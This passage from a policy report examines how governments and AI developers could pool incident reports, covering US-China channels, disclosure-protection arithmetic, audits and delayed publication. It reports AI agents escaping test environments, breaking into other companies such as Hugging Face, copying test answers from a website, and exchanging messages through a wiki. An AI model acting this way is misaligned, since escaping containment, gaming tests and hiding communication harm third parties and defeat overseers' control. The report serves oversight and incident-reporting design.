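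Most of these differences are only in the labels, and a simple conversion table would resolve them. Loss of control is harder to convert. The Chinese-led group discusses the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models under catastrophic and existential risks because the models went beyond their test environments, but an editor using the other scheme might well put the same break-ins under cyberattacks. If each government used the scheme it knew, one might report ten catastrophic-risk events and the other none from identical records.

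The definition of an incident is less of a problem, because the Chinese-led group's wording is very close to the OECD's and both require actual harm. This agreement between a Beijing publication and an organization of mostly Western governments is encouraging.

Both assessments leave out important subjects. The Chinese-led group excludes military AI, as the UN panel does. Neither assessment has a section on the concentration of power, and none of the Chinese-led group's five categories mentions censorship or state surveillance. Its publisher is close to China's internet regulator, so it was unlikely to include them. The group does cover AI's effects on schools and on equality of opportunity. It also takes a firmer line on superintelligence, urging caution in research as well as deployment until developers have established that such systems are safe and controllable.

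### Proposals for shared testing and reporting

Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh want laboratories in different countries to compare methods and run joint evaluations before they recognise one another's results. Each result would come with its test conditions, and testers would report what a model can do without safeguards separately from the risk that remains with safeguards in place. Leaving recognition until later is sensible, given that three friendly laboratories got very different results on the same mathematics test.

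However, Chinese institutes can't examine the leading American models as freely as Britain and the United States examined Kimi K3, because OpenAI and Anthropic keep their models closed and don't offer them in China. A joint exercise could start with open models from both countries, but that would leave out the strongest American systems.

The group suggests a common form for incidents, based on the OECD's framework, describing the event, the systems involved, and the type and severity of harm. It also proposes that countries share near misses, name specialist contacts, set deadlines for responding and hold joint exercises. One model is the World Health Organization's Polaris II exercise of April 2026, in which several countries practised their response to a major disease outbreak.

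The form has no field for how much a system was used, so it would produce counts but no rates. The group also doesn't say who would collect the forms. One possible host is the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China has promoted. Its founding agreement was signed by 29 countries in Shanghai in July 2026. The United States seems unlikely to send incident reports there, since it voted against even the appointment of the UN panel.

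### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The two governments have started to build a channel of their own. They held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, during trade talks in the United States, as Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the dialogue. On 25 September, at the end of President Xi Jinping's state visit, the White House announced further talks and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents.

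*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes both governments' texts, which are nearly identical except for the name of the talks. The White House calls them the Super Intelligence Dialogue, using President Trump's preferred term, and China's State Council calls them the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. The difference is harmless as long as both governments are referring to the same AI systems.

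Bessent said on 10 November that either side should be able to promptly warn the other about serious incidents. He also expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that nobody had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

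The next round was due on 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* in the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News. It is unclear whether it took place. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in mid-November, and Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the meeting includes this agreement.

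Other disputes could easily interrupt the talks. On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened limits on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Four days later, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent spoke of "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that the two governments need to get into the habit of talking before an emergency. Contributing to the same annual table would give their officials some practice.

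### What would count as an incident?

Experts disagree about when one government should alert the other. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo suggests one likely trigger is an agent that gets into websites or other online resources in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. If the victim were Chinese, an accident like the Hugging Face attack would meet Triolo's test but probably not Chan's.

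A shared table would also need a rule for deciding which country reports an event. The third case below is invented.

| Event | Developer | Operator | Victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | US | US | US |
| OpenAI's agent enters the Medicare portal | US | US | Australia |
| An American firm's agent, built on a Chinese open model, damages a Brazilian company's server | China | US | Brazil |

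If each government reported only incidents with victims on its own territory, the table would leave out the last two cases. If governments reported by developer, China would have to report the third, but the Chinese developer would probably never hear of it, because developers of open models can't see how others use them. Reporting by operator works best here, since the operator has the agent's logs. But a popular Chinese model could then cause many incidents that appear only in the American column, so the table would also need to list the developer's country.

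### What each side would have to disclose

Triolo notes that both governments would first need domestic rules that make their major AI companies report serious incidents. The United States has narrow state laws, and in October the White House demanded immediate disclosure. Since November 2025, China has required network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours. That rule mainly covers attacks on the operators' own networks and failures in them, so it may not cover a Chinese agent that breaks into someone else's network.

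Washington would then have to tell Beijing about failures inside leading US laboratories. If the Hugging Face attack had been secret, an entry on it would have revealed that OpenAI had an unreleased model capable of carrying it out. Beijing would have to disclose failures at companies that have so far published very little about them. The US government already calls Chinese models dangerous and could use the entries to justify new restrictions.

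In an emergency, the most valuable thing either government could disclose is that an AI agent was its own and had acted by accident. Hugging Face knew within days that an AI system had attacked it, but not whose system it was. If the target had been a Chinese power company and the agents American, officials in Beijing might have thought the attack was deliberate. A government's claim that an attack was accidental is believable only if it also reports minor accidents, and neither government would list attacks by its own intelligence services.

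A yearly table needs less detail than a warning. It could give the month, the kind of event, the severity, the countries involved and the number of days before the other government heard about it, and leave out the company, the model and the security flaw. That would be enough to show whether warnings were arriving faster.

Rates would be much harder to agree on. To calculate them, each country would have to disclose how many hours its developers' agents ran, which would help the other estimate how much computing power those developers have. For China, which is trying to get around American limits on chips, that figure may be more sensitive than the incidents. Each government could publish only the rate and keep the hours secret, but then neither could check the other's rate.

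## Designs for a pooled AI report, and the objections

Most proposals for an international report on frontier AI focus on who should write it and how much governments should take part. A pooled report also needs a way for rival developers to submit their figures without revealing them to one another.

### Two reports instead of one

In August 2024, a year before the UN panel existed, *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) recommended two separate reports. The paper grew out of an expert workshop held by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, and Oxford University's Oxford Martin School.

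The UN would produce one IPCC-style report on AI's benefits and risks, with close government involvement and cycles lasting several years. A separate international body, led mainly by independent scientists, would publish the other every year, covering only the risks of the most advanced systems.

Pouget and colleagues argue that one organisation could not do both jobs well. Involving governments wins their support but makes a report slower and less clear, as it does at the IPCC. The report's scope creates a similar conflict. Many countries worry more about missing the benefits of AI than about its dangers, and a report confined to risk may not win them over. Ireland's nominee complained that the tone of the 2024 interim report was "excessively negative". But if the UN covered everything those countries wanted, others might object that it was neglecting the risks.

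The paper names three possible hosts for the narrower report: the network of AI safety institutes, the OECD, and the International Science Council, a non-governmental body. The institutes were the natural choice to take over from the British-led report, but their future was uncertain. The OECD had experience but a limited membership, and the science council was less politically contentious but had weaker funding. For a pooled report, the OECD now looks like the best of the three because it has an incident monitor and company questionnaires. China is not a member, but the World Internet Conference report already relies on the OECD's incident data.

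The UN did not follow this advice. Its panel is close to what Pouget and colleagues warned against, a scientist-led process under the UN that might dilute the content on risk and still fail to win governments' commitment. The panel's brief on the Hugging Face attack was quick and direct, so the fear of dilution has not come true so far. The fear about commitment was better founded, since no government has committed to the panel's findings.

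Their narrower report would also draw on more kinds of data than the British-led one, which could not take in proprietary information. That would bring it closer to a pooled report. But companies would still choose what to share, and Pouget and colleagues expect conflicts of interest, legal concerns and competition to affect the choice.

### A science conference as the author

*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) proposes a different author, NeurIPS, a yearly AI research conference that more than 16,000 people attended in person in 2024. Bommasani distinguishes between producing evidence, synthesizing it and establishing what experts agree on. He considers the International AI Safety Report the best synthesis available, but argues that nobody is responsible for establishing what experts agree on.

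He chose NeurIPS because it attracts researchers from every part of the field and has a strong reputation outside it. The AI summits depend on politics. In 2023 US Vice-President Kamala Harris spoke at the British summit about the full range of AI risks. In 2025 her successor, J.D. Vance, told the Paris summit he had not come to talk about AI safety.

One objection is that AI researchers disagree too much. Bommasani replies that they need not agree on everything. Like the IPCC, they could discuss disputed findings at length instead of voting on them, state how certain each finding is, and record dissent. He also acknowledges that NeurIPS depends heavily on the AI industry for money, but thinks rules like those for reviewing papers could manage the conflict of interest. This seems optimistic, because a reviewer can withdraw from one paper much more easily than a conference can distance itself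 from its sponsors.

NeurIPS has no access to developers' incident logs, so it could not write a pooled report on its own. But it could help with the method, for example by settling what counts as an unauthorised action or whether a test measures what its makers claim. Researchers can debate such questions in public without seeing any company's figures.

### The scientists' letter

The open letter of 13 October 2026 calls for a register of failures. Its signatories include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and their number grew from around 400 to 499 within a week, according to InfoCom's *Έκκληση επιστημόνων για απομόνωση μοντέλων AI μετά τις παραβιάσεις σε δοκιμές* (2026). They were reacting to the year's break-ins. Besides the OpenAI and Anthropic cases, InfoCom reports that Meta's Muse Spark broke into another company during a test, and that the Chinese model Kimi K3 got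 around the limits of its test environment and copied answers from a public website.

The letter makes three main recommendations, which dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet* quotes:

1. Organisations that develop, deploy or test models capable of cyberattacks should adopt much stronger containment, and at first keep these models off the internet entirely (air-gapping).
2. An international body should set standards for giving such models more access safely, and should record containment failures.
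3. Organisations must report security incidents involving containment failures to this body, which would "eventually" make them public.

The signatories want publication "for both learning and accountability purposes", according to NDTV's *Experts Urge "Immediate Changes" To Prevent Rogue AI*. These purposes can conflict. If a report of a failure doesn't name the company, engineers can still learn from it, but the public can't hold the company to account.

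The headline of Nichols (2026), *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*, goes further than the letter. Arab48's *علماء يقترحون رقابة دولية لتوثيق إخفاقات خروج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة* (2026) points out that a letter cannot give a new body legal power over companies. The duty to report would therefore have to come from national laws or a treaty. Toby Walsh, an Australian signatory, compares the proposal to the study of air accidents and argues that countries can co-operate on reporting without adopting the same regulations. That might make the idea easier for the Trump administration to accept, since it opposes binding rules and has preferred a voluntary accord with six technology companies.

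Current laws leave a gap that such a register could fill. According to GovAI, Californian officials said that the Hugging Face attack did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI notified the EU, but EU rules do not require an independent investigation or make developers routinely share the lessons with one another. As late as the end of November 2026, Fischer and Presta (2026) wrote in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies decide how, when and what to report.

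Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign. According to CNA, he has argued that the incidents mainly reflect engineering failures rather than existential risks. The signatories partly agree. *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI* quotes them calling some incidents "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices". A register would be useful on either view, since engineers also need to know which mistakes others have made.

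The register would cover only containment failures, however, so it would miss a fraudster who uses a chatbot to write convincing messages, or a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice. Its totals could also be misleading. If every developer took its models off the internet, containment failures would probably fall even if the models were just as likely to try to break out. The body would therefore need to record failed attempts as well as successful ones.

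### What developers already tell one another

Under their March 2025 agreement, members of the Frontier Model Forum share information about weaknesses in models, such as ways to get around safeguards, and threats to models, such as attempts to gain unauthorised access. They also share information about capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, including offensive hacking and autonomous action.

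An agent that breaks into another company doesn't fit neatly into these subjects, because the Frontier Model Forum defines threats as attacks on models, and here the model is the attacker. Members could share what the incident revealed about the model's capabilities, but it isn't clear that they would have to describe the incident itself.

The agreement also limits how recipients may use the information. The forum's list of permitted uses includes improving safeguards, tests, monitoring and incident response, but not publishing statistics. An editor who asked OpenAI what it had learned from Anthropic would therefore probably get nothing. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute found that the details of how companies implemented and used the agreement were unclear.

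Still, the forum has solved one problem that a pooled report would face, which is that competition law restricts what rivals may tell one another. Its legal and technical arrangements let companies share safety information while complying with that law. The forum plans to invite other developers and is considering sharing information with governments. It could conceivably collect figures for a pooled report too, but readers would have good reason to doubt totals from a body that the reporting companies control.

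### How a total can give away one firm's figure

Suppose five developers each send a collector the number of times their agents broke into someone else's system. The figures are invented:

| Developer | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A | 40 |
| B | 12 |
| C | 5 |
| D | 2 |
| E | 1 |
| **Total** | **60** |

The collector publishes only the total of 60 incidents, but this does not fully hide each developer's count. B knows that 12 of the 60 are its own, so the other four developers had 48 between them and A had at most 48. That upper limit is within eight of A's true figure, and B found it without seeing any of A's data.

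Other readers can make the same calculation, but less precisely:

| Who calculates | Own incidents subtracted | Upper limit for A | Amount above A's true 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 12 | 48 | 8 (20%) |
| C | 5 | 55 | 15 (38%) |
| D | 2 | 58 | 18 (45%) |
| E | 1 | 59 | 19 (48%) |
| An outsider | 0 | 60 | 20 (50%) |

The second-largest contributor can always get closest to the largest, because it has the most to subtract. Statistical offices have the same problem when they publish, say, the total sales of an industry with one dominant company. One of their solutions is the p-percent rule. They publish a total only if the contributions of everyone except the two largest come to at least p% of the largest:

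total − largest − second largest ≥ p% × largest

Here the left side is 60 − 40 − 12 = 8, the number of incidents the smaller developers have between them. If p is 10, they must have at least 4 (10% of 40), so the collector can publish the total. If p is 25, they must have at least 10, so the collector must withhold the total.

Statistical offices often keep p secret because knowing it would help B estimate A's count. Suppose B knows that it is second to A and that the collector uses 10%. Since the collector published the total, the three smaller developers must have had at least a tenth as many incidents as A. A and those three had 48 in total, so A had at most 48 ÷ 1.1, which rounds down to 43. Knowing p has lowered B's upper limit for A from 48 to 43.

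More participants would help. If a sixth developer joined with 3 incidents, the smaller developers would have 11 between them and the total would pass at 25%. But frontier AI has few large developers, and several of them might refuse to take part.

The rule also assumes that B knows only its own figure. If C, D and E had each published theirs, B could calculate A's exactly:

60 − 12 − 5 − 2 − 1 = 40

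Revisions could also reveal which developer reported an incident. Developers keep finding old incidents, so the collector would have to correct past totals. If the total for 2026 rose from 60 to 63 just after D announced that it had searched its old logs, readers could guess that the extra three came from D. The collector would do better to make all revisions on one day each year.

Breaking the total down by type of incident would leave the collector with more withheld figures to protect. Suppose the collector withheld the number of data thefts because only A had any, but published the total of 60 incidents and the counts for every other type, which added up to 45. Any reader could work out that A had 15 thefts. The collector would also have to withhold the count for at least one other type, even if nobody had asked for it to be secret.

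### Ranges, delay, a trusted collector and consent

The collector could publish a range, such as 50 to 69 incidents. B could then be certain only that A had at most 57, which is 43% above the true figure. But the range would hide a rise of nearly a third, from 52 to 68. An increase from 69 to 70 would move the total into the next range and might make headlines.

A competitor could still do the subtraction after a delay, but the answer would be less useful. A customer choosing between developers will probably care less about A's incidents from two years ago. Governments would lose much more from the delay, because at the doubling rate that the UN panel reports, agents would be handling tasks 11 to 64 times as long by the time the figures appeared.

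A trusted collector could see each developer's figures and publish findings that reveal less about those figures than a total would. For example, it could report that the incident rate fell at four of the five developers. A total can hide such changes. If one developer's incidents fell from 40 to 20 while the others' combined incidents rose from 20 to 40, the total would still be 60. But readers would have to trust the collector, whereas anyone can recompute the WMO's temperature figure from open data.

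Developers could also calculate the total without showing their figures to anyone. A would split its 40 into five random numbers that add up to 40, such as 17, −30, 25, 9 and 19, keep one and send one to each of the others. The others would do the same with their figures. Each developer would then add up the five numbers it held and announce the result, and the five results would add up to 60. No single developer would see enough numbers to reconstruct a rival's figure directly. No one would have to trust a collector with the raw data, but B could still subtract its 12 from the total. Checking would also be harder, since nobody outside A would know that A had claimed 40.

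Consent is the simplest remedy. If A agreed to the risk of exposure, the collector could publish the exact total even when it failed the p-percent rule. But A might agree in a good year and refuse in a bad one, so readers could lose the figure when it mattered most. Publishing A's own figure would also expose the others. Once everyone knew that A had 40 of the 60 incidents, C could subtract its own 5 from the remaining 20 and conclude that B had at most 15, which is within three of B's true figure.

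Every remedy has drawbacks, so the editors should first decide which incidents warrant anonymity for the developer. A break-in at another company affects people who had no say in the developer's tests, so the case for naming the developer is strong. Anonymity makes more sense for near misses, which outsiders may never hear of unless the developer reports them. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, which examines nine reporting systems in other industries, discusses mandatory thresholds and voluntary channels together. A report could similarly name the developers behind serious incidents and pool the near misses anonymously.

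### Would honest firms look worst?

Careful developers find more incidents, so they could lose customers and face more lawsuits if the counts were published. Their managers would then have a reason to search less.

Independent tests of the developers' monitoring could reduce this problem. Suppose an auditor stages 20 harmless break-outs in each developer's systems without warning the monitoring team. A notices 16 of them, or 80%, while B notices 5, or 25%. Dividing the incidents each reported by the share it noticed gives:

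A: 40 ÷ 0.80 = 50

B: 12 ÷ 0.25 = 48

The estimates are nearly equal, even though A reported more than three times as many incidents as B. The staged break-outs would have to resemble real ones, and 20 would be too few for a precise comparison. With 5 out of 20 noticed, B's true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 49%, so the estimate of its incidents could range from about 24 to 140. Even so, readers would learn that B's low count is weak evidence of how its agents behave.

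Legal protection would also help. GovAI recommends pilot schemes that reward candid, early reporting with a safe harbour, meaning some protection from legal consequences. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* also proposes a safe harbour, along with a financial incentive. Developers would pay a deposit and get it back in stages if they took part in good faith.

The payment would have to be large to work. If a developer had paid $50 million and was due to get $10 million back each year, it would still gain by hiding an incident that would cost it $30 million in lost contracts, if nobody caught it. The collector would also need some way to judge good faith. A developer that reported nothing might have had a safe year or stopped looking for incidents, and without audits it would get its money back either way.

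None of this would entirely remove the disadvantage of reporting honestly. A journalist could still write that developer A had 40 incidents and developer B had 12. The editors could at least print the detection rate beside each count, and refuse to print a count for any developer that would not let auditors test its monitoring.

### Could secrets leak?

The p-percent rule and similar methods protect numbers, but written descriptions can also identify a company. If an anonymous entry mentioned an agent that filed visa applications, anyone who followed the news would think of Anthropic.

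The collector's archive would be a more serious risk. It might contain passwords, unpatched software flaws and detailed accounts of how agents escaped. Criminals and foreign intelligence services would want it. An AI agent trying to cheat on a test might also try to obtain it, as the attack on Hugging Face showed.

A yearly report doesn't need such an archive. Developers could keep the logs on their own premises and send the collector a short form for each incident, with a reference number. Auditors could then visit and compare a random sample of forms with the logs. This works only if developers have kept the logs, and GovAI wants governments to specify what data developers must preserve. A developer could still mislead the auditors by altering its records before the visit. That would be risky, because it would have to alter them across many systems without any employee speaking out.

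### Would governments water it down?

Governments have weakened IPCC summaries by insisting on changes to the wording, and they could do the same to an AI report that needed their approval. Pouget and colleagues therefore suggest keeping the annual report on risk independent, with only modest links to the UN's report, such as shared advisers and joint events.

An independent author cannot prevent governments from interfering before the report is written. A government could exclude military systems, adopt a definition that its own companies would rarely meet, or tell those companies not to take part. The White House's brief block on British testing showed how easily this could happen. In a pooled report, these decisions would matter more than the final wording, because a table of numbers contains little text for diplomats to soften.

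The editors could fix the definitions in advance, as WMO does, and list every developer that declined to report, with the reason it gave. If a government ordered its companies to withdraw, readers would see several blank rows where there had been numbers the year before, and would know whom to ask about the missing figures.

Excluding governments altogether would also weaken the report, because developers can ignore a group of scientists and only governments can make them answer. The practical choice is therefore to give governments a say over the duty to report and the definitions, but not over the results.

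### Is once a year too slow?

An annual report is too slow for warnings. A developer that discovers a new way for agents to escape should tell others within hours or days. The letter's register could record incidents throughout the year, and the annual report could use those entries to calculate rates and trends.

A yearly form might also miss a kind of failure that its designers did not expect. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, explain that risk analysis works well in nuclear power and aerospace because engineers can usually specify in advance how a system might fail. This is much harder for general-purpose AI, which operates in open-ended environments. If the 2026 form had asked only about stolen data and damaged systems, it might have missed agents that took over a quiet wiki to exchange messages.

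The form should therefore include a space for incidents that fit none of its categories. The editors could add a category when several developers described the same new problem, and note the year they added it. Readers would then know that a rise from zero to 30 incidents might only reflect the new category. Jackson and colleagues also want institutions that can keep risk models up to date as evidence arrives. Even imperfect yearly rates would be better inputs to those models than experts' guesses.

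### Would publication help attackers?

A count of 60 break-ins gives an attacker nothing to use, but a detailed account of how an agent got past a particular company's defences might help one, especially if it were published before the company had repaired them. The scientists allow for this in their letter by asking for incidents to become public only "eventually", but they do not say how long the delay should be.

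Software companies face a similar problem, and security researchers commonly give them time to repair a flaw before describing it in public. This works less well when the weakness is in the model itself. The developer may need months of further training to fix it, and if the model is open, people can keep running the old version indefinitely. A fixed three-month delay would be enough for a leaked password but not for a reliable way to make an open model ignore its safeguards.

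Jackson and colleagues argue for tiered disclosure, which gives different groups different amounts of detail. If an agent used a stolen password to leave its test environment, the public might see the month, the developer, the severity and the fact that a password was involved. Other developers would learn the technique immediately so they could check their own systems. Only vetted investigators would read the agent's full transcript.

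The drawback is that most readers could not check the public version. A developer might also claim that a fact was dangerous when it was merely embarrassing, so someone independent would have to decide what to withhold. That person could require an expiry date for each deletion, after which the developer would have to publish the missing passage or justify withholding it again.
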